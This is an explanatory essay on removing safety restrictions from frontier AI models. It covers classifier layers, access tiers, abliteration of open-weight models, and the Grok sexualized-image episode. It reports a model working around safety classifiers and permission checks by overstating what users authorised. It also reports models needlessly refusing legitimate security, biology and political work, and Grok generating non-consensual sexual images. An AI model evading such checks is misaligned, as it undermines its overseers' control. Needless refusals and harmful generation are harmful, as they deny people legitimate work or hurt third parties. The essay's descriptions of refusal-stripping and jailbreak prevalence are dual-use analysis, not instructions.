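# Removing safety restrictions from capable AI systems: the case for and against

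## What the restrictions are and what removing them means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and the companies that build them limit both what the models will do and who may use them. The companies train models to refuse some requests, run filters on conversations, write prohibitions into contracts, and reserve the least restricted versions for vetted customers. Measures like these are called safeguards. Critics sometimes call them "muzzles", a loaded word that suggests the model is a creature under restraint, when most of the dispute is about what people may do with it. "Safeguard" slightly favors developers, but it is the usual term.

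Some developers, customers and governments want safeguards loosened or removed, which can involve several quite different acts. A company that retunes a filter can undo the change within weeks, but a company that publishes its model for download cannot undo the release. Whether a change can be reversed depends on where the safeguard is located.

### The four layers

Many of the hard cases are dual-use requests, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Suppose a student asks a model to find security flaws in a piece of software. Its maintainers need a list of the flaws to fix them, and an attacker could use the same list to break in. Four layers of safeguards affect the response the student gets.

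Trained refusals are part of the model itself. After a network has learned from an enormous body of text, its developer trains it further on demonstrations and ratings from people or other AI systems. This fine-tuning teaches the model to decline, or "refuse", certain requests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training is only as good as the ratings behind it, and raters make mistakes and disagree. The student's request would probably pass this layer. Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names, Claude Fable for the public and Claude Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report for the September versions, records that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding tasks about as often as other recent Claude models and still helped with dual-use security work.

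Users can sometimes get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse by using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks are plentiful. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

Partly for that reason, developers add another layer outside the model. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic, its classifier for computer security works in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the main model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A language model trained on examples of forbidden exchanges then examines the conversation, and the results from both stages determine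 whether to block. After a block, the user may get no answer. With Fable, the system more often sends the request to a weaker model as a fallback and tells the user it has done so.

A classifier can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin also limits the damage from weak jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches material that was unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas a universal jailbreak gives access to a whole class of harmful behaviour.

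For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted security requests into four categories. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and penetration testing is an attempt to break into a system in order to test its defences.)

| Category | Examples | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better confine access to known good actors |
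| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Flaw-finding appears in two rows because the company split it according to uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a model. If other widely available models can already find a flaw, an attacker gains little when Fable finds it too, while a defender can still fix it.

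The response to the student's request would have changed within a few months. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, used almost this example in an interview with Reuters. The system would decline the request and fall back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*. Since Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic has let every user look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Its classifiers still block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software ships, because attackers more often work without the source. They would also block the student's request for a working exploit, since exploit generation and penetration testing were still on Fable 5.2's blocked list in November, according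 to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

Usage policies are contract terms that set out what customers may do with a model. They cover who does the work and under what authorisation, which in Anthropic's account separates a legitimate penetration test from a crime. A classifier can hardly distinguish these cases, because a student checking her own project may type the same words as one probing her bank. The policy does not stop the model from answering either student, but it gives the developer grounds to act afterwards. That requires records, and with the launch of Fable 5 Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many separate requests.

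Limits on access determine which version of the model the student can reach. An ordinary account gives her Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes verification programmes through which organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs a similar two-tier system. An intermediate option, Claude Security, runs Mythos over a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, but the customer cannot prompt Mythos directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour requires direct access, because a malicious user cannot steer the model without it.

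### What counts as removing a restriction

Developers largely decide for themselves which safeguards a model needs. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models by December 2025. These policies commit the companies to testing whether a model is nearing a dangerous level of ability, for instance at helping to develop biological weapons. Some laws now affect these choices too, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. Who can loosen a safeguard, and who can tighten it again, depends on the method used to loosen it.

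*Narrowing a classifier* is the mildest of these acts, and the developer can do it alone. Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost every biology question, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Over several weeks, Anthropic's staff revised the classifier's written rules to exempt harmless topics, taking comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then built new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% as a result. Later in the year, blocks of all kinds fell by about 55% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in early testing, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. These are Anthropic's own figures. Blocks also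 fall whether a classifier becomes more accurate or just laxer, so the rate of false negatives is needed to distinguish the two.

A developer can reverse such a change quickly. In June, Amazon researchers found a prompting technique that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic trained a stricter classifier in under three weeks. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

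*Lifting a safeguard for vetted users* leaves it in place for everyone else. The developer chooses the users, though a government may insist on being involved. On June 12, 2026, the US government responded to the Amazon finding with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. The government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. The episode shows that a developer can quickly withdraw access to a model that runs on servers it controls, but users keep whatever they have already learned or built with it.

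*Changing contract terms* requires both parties to agree. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports. The parties can loosen or tighten terms as quickly as they can renegotiate a contract. New terms don't change the software, so a customer with permission for some use will still run into the model's refusals and the classifiers unless the developer changes those too.

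*Running a reduced-safeguard model internally* means that the developer's own staff, or testers it has engaged, use a version with some refusals or classifiers switched off. One reason to do this is to measure what the underlying model can do, as part of a risk assessment. Anthropic ran its published security tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off for this reason. Its training process also produces a version with no safeguards, which the company calls "helpful-only". The developer alone decides when to run such models and can restore the safeguards at any time. Outsiders know little about how it makes these decisions. Ziosi and colleagues find that far less is known about internal deployment than about public release, and they cite researchers who suspect that formal controls over it may be largely absent.

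*Releasing the weights* is the one act that nobody can reverse. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. For downloaded copies, the developer can't run a classifier, inspect logs or close accounts. It can attach licence terms but has little means of detecting violations. The trained refusals are the only safeguard that remains in the file, and anyone who has the file can remove them. A startup called Abliteration did this to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, about a month after its release. The company used a process called orthogonalization to find and remove the mechanism behind the refusals, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. It advertises the result for offensive security work, but kept a few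 limits of its own, including a bar on text describing child sexual abuse.

Researchers have looked for safeguards that would keep working after a model is released. "Unlearning" methods try to delete a dangerous ability from a finished model, but Ziosi and colleagues conclude that determined users can easily restore it through prompting or further training. Filtering the training data, so that the model never learns the material, looks more durable for complex subjects such as science and engineering, but it is costly and error-prone, and does little against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

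### Limits on users and the model's own disposition

All five acts change what people are allowed to use a model for. How the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it is a separate matter, which researchers call alignment. It includes whether the model deceives the person it works for, keeps to its task, or evades supervision.

Switching off a classifier should not change a model's alignment, because the classifier is a separate program and the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic relied on this in June when it inferred that Fable 5 would show about as little misaligned behaviour as Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. Its automated tests had found a low level of such behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8.

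Altering the weights is riskier in this respect, because fine-tuning trains the refusals and the rest of the model's conduct into the same network. Removing the refusals may therefore disturb other behaviour, and stripped models can behave quite differently from their originals. The two ideas also overlap in how developers measure them. Anthropic's tests count cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behaviour, alongside deception, so a model that helped anyone with anything would score worse even if it never deceived its user.

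Some safeguards restrain the model as well as the user. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Even so, safety depends more on the model's disposition when there are fewer outside checks.

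### The competitive settings

People who call for looser safeguards usually point to a rival. In commercial markets the rival is another company whose model refuses less, and in computer security it is the attacker. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, a post on the security firm's blog, imagines a defender whose model refuses a task during a crisis while the intruder runs an unrestricted model on private machines. Unrestricted models may become more common. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, an update on the programme that gives Mythos to defenders, forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards.

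Armed forces buy AI systems to use against adversaries, and they may object to a supplier's limits on what a weapon or an intelligence system can do. The main rivalry between nations is between the United States and China. Besides security and biology, Fable's classifiers watch for distillation, which means training a competing model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale distillation attempts to train models in authoritarian countries, so removing that safeguard would help China catch up rather than strengthen the United States.

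## The case for loosening restrictions

Some people want safeguards loosened because of rivalry, but an earlier argument was that safeguards lead to censorship. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay calling for larger and faster development of AI. He objected to companies training chatbots to avoid hate speech and misinformation. He wrote that AI would probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", and that a small group of "partisan social engineers" wanted to impose its views on it. He based his argument mainly on social media, where he thought that removing even "egregiously terrible" posts had led outside groups to demand more removals. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, noted that Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far, and that he accepted some limits,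 such as a ban on inciting violence.

People who make the case today have products, customers and examples to point to. They disagree about how much to remove:

- OpenAI relaxed its rules on controversial topics in 2025. It still forbids its models to give detailed instructions for building a bomb or violating someone's privacy.
- Elon Musk's company xAI promotes its chatbot, Grok, as less filtered than its rivals. Even so, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets out a "basic refusal policy", under which Grok declines requests that show clear intent to commit crimes that could severely harm others.
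- The computer scientist Andrew Ng, writing in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), would keep refusals for clearly criminal acts and for detailed directions on hurting oneself or others.
- Abliteration, the startup that sells a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals, bars text describing self-harm as well as child sexual abuse, according to Gizmodo. It leaves most other limits to its customers.
- Philipp Emanuel Weidmann develops Heretic, a tool that strips refusals from open-weight models. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable in the first place.

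Except perhaps for Weidmann, they would all keep some limits, so most of the argument is about where the limits should go and who should set them.

### Needless refusals drive customers away

The commercial argument has three premises:

1. Models refuse a good deal of legitimate work.
2. Customers get less for their money when a model turns their work away.
3. Another supplier has a model of similar quality that will do the work, and switching is cheap.

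If all three hold, a company that keeps needless refusals loses customers and makes nobody safer.

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about security and biology. Abliteration has built a business on complaints like these. Its *AI refusal alternative for legitimate security, defense, and safety work* (2026) lists the customers it wants, most of whom need harmful-looking text for a protective purpose. A company that moderates online content needs thousands of examples of scams and harassment to train its filters. A security team needs exploits for tests that the system's owner has authorised, and an AI developer needs hostile prompts to check its own safeguards. Abliteration says mainstream suppliers often refuse such work because of its topic, without considering who the customer is or what they have permission to do. It considers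 training data its most valuable line of business.

The service is designed to make switching easy. It accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a customer's programmers need to change little more than a web address, an access key and the model name. In *Model provider for refusal-heavy workflows*, Abliteration invites prospective customers to open a free account and, before paying, run the prompts that are failing elsewhere. In October the company added a cheaper model built on one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

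None of this shows how many customers have left a mainstream supplier. Complaints are a poor guide to departures, and Gizmodo describes Abliteration's market as a subgroup of annoyed developers. But the argument depends most on the refusals being needless. Removing a refusal is a pure gain only if it never prevented any harm. If it also stopped some attacks, the benefit of removing it has to be weighed against the added harm, and the size of the customer base doesn't settle which is greater.

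A supplier often can't tell from a request alone which refusals are needless, but the company Abliteration argues that the customer can. It sells a "Policy Gateway" that uses each customer's own rules to allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate every request, and logs the decision. In the demonstration on its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the rules allow a security team's request for code that exploits a known flaw but refuse a request for help harassing a coworker.

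This is a reasonable answer for a bank that wants to control its own staff. It does much less to stop a customer who is the attacker, since the gateway is optional and the customer writes the rules. By default, Abliteration also keeps no prompts or answers. Many customers want this for sensitive work, but it leaves the company without the records that Anthropic uses to look for attacks spread over many requests. The company says the service is for legitimate use only because it has "positioned" the product for authorised work, but that describes its marketing and doesn't verify who is buying.

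### Adults should be free to ask, learn and create

Many people already believe that adults may read and write books about whatever they like without giving anyone a reason, and the argument from freedom extends this belief to chatbots. People who make the argument say that a chatbot's answer is closer to a book or a search result than to an act, and that a handful of companies now decide which answers most users get. They conclude that a company needs a strong reason to refuse, such as a risk of serious harm, and that controversy or offence is not enough.

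In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Weidmann compares AI to a search engine and says that having a "very small set of entities" decide what is acceptable creates "a stifling intellectual climate".

OpenAI adopted a milder version in February 2025, when it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to "intellectual freedom", which means that its models may discuss any idea unless doing so would cause serious harm. They should be willing to explore any topic from any perspective, without steering the user towards an agenda. The update also set out a chain of command, in which OpenAI's platform rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Developers and users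 cannot override the platform rules, but most of the document consists of defaults that they can change.

Some observers doubted the motive for the change. Heise's *Model Specs* connected it to technology executives' efforts to get close to President Trump, and noted that OpenAI had recently removed warnings that users had entered sensitive territory. The timing lends this some support, but the motive has little bearing on whether the principle is right. The change was also less radical in practice than its wording suggested. Heise found that ChatGPT still described the flat earth as a conspiracy narrative.

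The principle addresses a real problem. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, examined how models handle requests for political speech. In one exchange, Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, warned that creating materials critical of governments, especially for protests, could put people at risk. In other refusals, models gave no explanation or cited law or policy. Users may not realise that a different model would have helped, because biases of this kind are hard to detect from a single conversation.

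OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec again in October 2026. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it also drops most of the rules on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

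Relying more on a model's judgment could reduce needless refusals, because a model that works out what a user is trying to do is less likely to refuse based on the topic alone. It could also make the model more paternalistic, if it decides it knows better than the user. The new text addresses this risk with the example of an angry email, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model may point out that the user could regret sending the email, but it must leave the choice to the user, even if it expects them to change their mind. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found that the Spec's absolute prohibitions were unchanged and that the document as a whole was similar to the old one in practice. So the rewrite changes how OpenAI wants its models to reason, but it is only weak evidence that the company has continued to loosen restrictions on what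 they will do.

In 2023 Musk also complained about "training A.I. to be woke" and proposed a "maximum truth-seeking A.I." instead. Nearly the same phrase appears in the mission statement of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The company's *Acceptable Use Policy*, now under the name SpaceXSI, aims to "maximize your control" over the service, provided that customers obey the law, don't hurt people and respect its guardrails. On Musk's view, a model trained to avoid taboo subjects will also be wrong about them. R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* goes further and asserts that training a model to avoid some subjects makes it less trustworthy on all of them. That is an empirical claim, and the essay cites no experiment for it.

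xAI's own record is awkward for the claim about truth. In February 2025, users found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported the reply of Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's chief engineer. A former OpenAI employee had made the change, he said, Musk had played no part, and the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. He regarded the episode as proof that the system worked, since xAI lets users read those instructions. He has a point about openness. But a company that relaxes its refusals still has many other ways to shape what its model tells people.

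The most important premise here is that getting an answer from a model resembles reading. This is plausible for a conversation about politics or history, but much less so when the model writes a working exploit or operates a computer for the user. OpenAI draws its line roughly there, between discussing an idea and giving detailed instructions for harm.

Critics object that some users are minors and that people who don't use these systems can also be harmed. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, rated Grok's risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and cited poor age verification. Apple's store listed the app as suitable from age 13. The assessment, as quoted by Lawfare, also found that Grok had sexually explicit conversations with teenage users. Grok has also produced antisemitic text and sexualised images of people of all ages, according to Axios'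 *AI leaders versus Elon Musk*. Musk blamed users for "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts and said the company later fixed the faults.

The R Street Institute replies more generally that governments should prosecute crimes such as fraud and extortion without restricting what the model can say. This works best when a court can identify the offender and the victim can recover. It offers little to a 14-year-old who is harmed by the conversation itself. The institute also mainly opposes state laws, not company policies. It supports a lawsuit in which xAI argues that Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. The amendment restrains governments, so if xAI is right, other developers are equally free to keep their models' refusals.

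### Attackers obey no usage policy

Ng published his letter in July 2026, after an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a commercial model then refused to help the responders analyse the attack logs. They turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. Ng concluded that safeguards had got in the way of the defence. His more general argument runs as follows:

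1. People who intend harm ignore usage policies and can get a model that has no working safeguards.
2. That model is nearly as capable as the restricted ones.
3. Honest users follow the rules, and many of them stay with restricted models.

So each additional safeguard takes something from defenders and very little from attackers.

Attackers can find such models. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public put the number of models on Hugging Face with their refusals stripped out at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. It also describes a cybercrime forum where one user, apparently hindered by a model's guardrails, asked how to get around them to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic.

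Some of the best evidence for the premise comes from Anthropic, which draws the opposite conclusion. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. They also altered the model to remove its refusals and ran it through three public tests of whether a model turns down dangerous requests. The original had scored about 90% on each test, while the altered version scored 3%, 2% and 12% and lost no significant capability. Anthropic took these results as a warning about open-weight models, but someone who shares Ng's view can read them as showing that the restrictions on Claude no longer keep much from anyone.

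That reading depends most on the premise that open-weight models are nearly as capable as restricted ones. Ng wrote that open-weight models "have almost caught up", while the International AI Safety Report, which Michigan Public cites, put them less than a year behind. Safeguards could still matter even if both descriptions are accurate. If a restricted model can find flaws that no open-weight model can find yet, keeping attackers away from it gives defenders some months to fix them.

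Limits also restrict some dishonest users, because some attackers try the restricted models anyway. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that over the previous eight months it had detected several attempts to use Claude to help develop biological weapons, and others involving software for conventional weapons such as guided rockets. Ng can accept this, since he would still refuse clearly criminal requests. But his argument then covers only dual-use work, and a developer who adopts it still has to distinguish dual-use requests from criminal ones and will sometimes get it wrong.

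Weidmann answers that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". Ng similarly compares AI to a hammer, arguing that a manufacturer can make a hammer only so safe and that whether it helps or harms depends mostly on how responsibly people use it. The comparison is weakest when the model supplies expertise that the user lacks, because a hammer supplies none.

Selling a product to defenders doesn't keep it away from attackers. Abliteration advertised its cheaper October model to "defenders" in the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Wright (2026) pointed out in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* that others might be interested too.

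### Whoever holds back loses ground

The competitive argument applies to both companies and countries. It assumes that rivals won't hold back, that safeguards slow down whoever keeps them, and that falling behind would be worse than the harm looser safeguards might cause.

In his letter, Ng quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI. Sacks sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do: "We're only making ourselves less competitive." Trump often says, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated that line at a White House summit in September 2026. His company still keeps some of the most conspicuous safeguards in the industry, so it is evidently possible to believe in the race without believing that refusals will lose it.

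When a company loses a contract over safety measures, it gives up the revenue and the customer gets a model anyway. The clearest example among companies is military. After Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract in a dispute over safety measures, xAI and OpenAI signed agreements to supply the armed forces. Jon McNeill, a former president of Tesla, told Axios that Musk pushes the boundaries on safety guardrails where others won't compromise.

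Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, makes a related argument for open-weight models. He published an open letter in July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on domestic use of Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that startups, universities and public institutions can build on open weights without training a model themselves or "paying frontier-model prices for every task", and that safeguards improve when a broad community of researchers can inspect a model. Meta and Microsoft endorsed the letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Ng goes further and accuses proprietary developers of stoking fear to hamper their open-weight competitors.

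The R Street Institute's version of the argument is that China wants world-class AI but also wants to control what people can ask, and that the United States would give up its advantage by pressing developers to build more cautious models. It cites private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. This argument seems to conflict with Sacks's complaint that Chinese models are the permissive ones. They can both be right if Chinese developers restrict politics and American developers restrict security and biology, but then neither country is competing with an unrestricted rival. American models also already refused many requests when those investments were made, so the refusals can't have deterred many investors.

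The argument depends most on the premise that safeguards slow down whoever keeps them, but how far this is true varies greatly between safeguards. If Claude declines to write malware for a member of the public, Anthropic's researchers lose nothing, because they can run a reduced-safeguard model internally. A refusal that blocks a biologist or a security firm is a greater hindrance. Classifiers that detect distillation instead protect the American lead.

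Another objection is that rivals respond to each other. If one side loosens its safeguards and the other follows, neither gains an advantage and both face more risk. Trump answers that a slowdown would only help China, which assumes that China will go ahead whatever the United States does. That may be true of training more capable models, but the argument is harder to apply to safeguards on models already in use, because a country that keeps its own models from helping criminals gets some of the benefit at home even if its rival does nothing.

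Abliteration, a Californian company, sells altered Chinese models, so it doesn't fit the picture of two national teams. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "alarming" that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation, and that American technology was helping to develop and run the models.

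## The case for keeping restrictions

Most people who defend safeguards admit that safeguards get in the way of honest users, but argue that they can still be worth having if they prevent harm that is very large, irreparable, or inflicted on people who had no say in the matter. They also doubt that a country gains much by doing without safeguards. These arguments are strongest for a few narrow kinds of request and don't support every refusal. For example, they don't support refusing to help with a protest leaflet, because that doesn't prevent a catastrophe.

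### A small chance of a very large loss

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to keep a biology classifier that blocks many harmless questions. Most of the people it blocks lose a few minutes. Very occasionally, though, it might stop someone from starting an epidemic. The expected-value argument weights each outcome by its probability and compares the totals. On this reasoning, the developer should keep the classifier if

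(e × p − q) × D > C

where

- C is the yearly cost of the harmless requests that the classifier blocks
- D is the damage a catastrophe would do, in the same units
- p is the yearly probability that someone would cause the catastrophe with the model's help but could not do so without it
- e is the share of those attempts that the classifier stops
- q is the yearly probability that the classifier lets a catastrophe happen by blocking work that would have prevented it.

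Even a small p can be enough to justify keeping the classifier. In an invented example, the classifier blocks 10 million harmless requests a year at a cost of $20 each, so C is $200 million, and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. If the classifier stops every attempt and never blocks protective work, it is worth keeping whenever p is above 1 in 50,000. If it stops only half of the attempts, p has to be above 1 in 25,000.

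Reducing false positives strengthens the case for keeping the remaining restrictions. Anthropic cut its biology fallbacks by about 85%. The same cut here would lower C to $30 million and the first threshold to roughly 1 in 333,000, provided the classifier still caught as many attackers.

The argument requires an estimate of p, which is very hard to make. Nobody has a track record that would establish a yearly probability of 1 in 50,000, and careful people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The argument can also seem to justify almost any restriction if someone imagines a large enough disaster. Asking for a concrete route from the request to the harm helps prevent this. The estimate also depends on the evidence about biological and cyber uplift, because p counts only the catastrophes that the model itself makes possible.

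A blocked request may come from a virologist working on a vaccine or a security team responding to an attack. People who make the argument often leave out this risk, q, and compare a disaster only with many small inconveniences. If q is greater than e × p, the classifier makes a catastrophe more likely, and a larger D increases the expected harm. Andrew Ng's complaint about the Hugging Face incident is, in effect, that q is large in computer security. So the size of the possible disaster can't settle the question unless safeguards hinder attackers more than the people trying to stop them.

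### Harm to people outside the transaction

A company that makes its model stricter loses business, because blocked customers complain and some leave. If it makes the model laxer, much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product and so can't cancel a subscription, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer. Economists call this a negative externality, and they expect an unregulated market to produce too much of whatever causes it.

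Courts and regulators can make an AI company pay for some of the harm its model causes if the victims can show that the model contributed and the company can afford to pay. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so even a perfect liability system would give it too little reason to guard against the largest disasters.

The same reasoning applies to benefits. When a security firm fixes a flaw in a widely used program, millions of people are safer and pay nothing for it. A market therefore also undercounts the loss from refusing to help that firm. It is hard to say which error is larger for dual-use work. The judgment is much easier when a use has obvious victims and almost no legitimate purpose, as with the sexualised pictures of real people that Grok produced in the winter of 2025–26.

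### Grok's images of real people

Grok has an account on X, the social network that Elon Musk also controls. From December 2025, any user could ask the account to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, traced the surge to December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting then, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The reporters used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

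The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from an eleven-day period. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about three million sexualised images in total. This estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children. Computer Weekly reported that AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok around the end of December. In that study, 53% of images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people presenting as women.

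None of these figures is a count of victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not look at the prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures that Grok made from text alone. The Center also counted swimwear as revealing clothing. It extrapolated its much-quoted figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children from 101 images in the sample, and chance alone could move that figure by about a fifth in either direction. Even after a large downward correction, the total would still be enormous. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for faked sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak.

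xAI changed the product in stages. On January 8 it limited image creation on X to paying users, which greatly reduced the volume. About a week later X said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private.

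The changes did not end the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people after users said the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform.

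Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January, and several other governments opened investigations. By early December 2026 the main proceedings stood as follows:

- In Britain, the regulator Ofcom opened a case on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that in October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had made no provisional finding by then. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
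- A British member of parliament, Jess Asato, asked the High Court in July to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reported.
- The European Union was still investigating X under its Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a risk.
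- The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a separate ban, in force since December 2, on AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented. Providers now need adequate technical safeguards before they can put a system on the EU market, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.
- Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23 under their consumer protection laws.

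Virginia alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push a lagging product. Rankin (2026) reports in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that the suit quotes Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean a person is underage. Virginia also argues that limiting the tool to subscribers merely made the abuse profitable. The company, now called SpaceXSI, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool and that it reports offenders to the police. No court has ruled on the states' claims. Virginia alleges that xAI removed some safeguards and never built others, but how much of each is unclear.

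The case fits the externality argument well. On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. The women in the pictures had no part in the transaction and could only complain. Eleven months later, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had decided whether X broke the law, so any penalty will come long after X benefited. The partial fix shows that even a crude safeguard can prevent a lot of harm within days.

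The Grok case is an easy one, though, because hardly anyone has a legitimate need to undress a stranger in an image, so blocking such requests rarely gets in the way of honest users. Someone can condemn what Grok did and still want looser rules on security research or political speech.

### Removals that nobody can undo

xAI could change Grok's settings within two weeks because it runs the model on its own servers. A developer that has published the weights can't do that.

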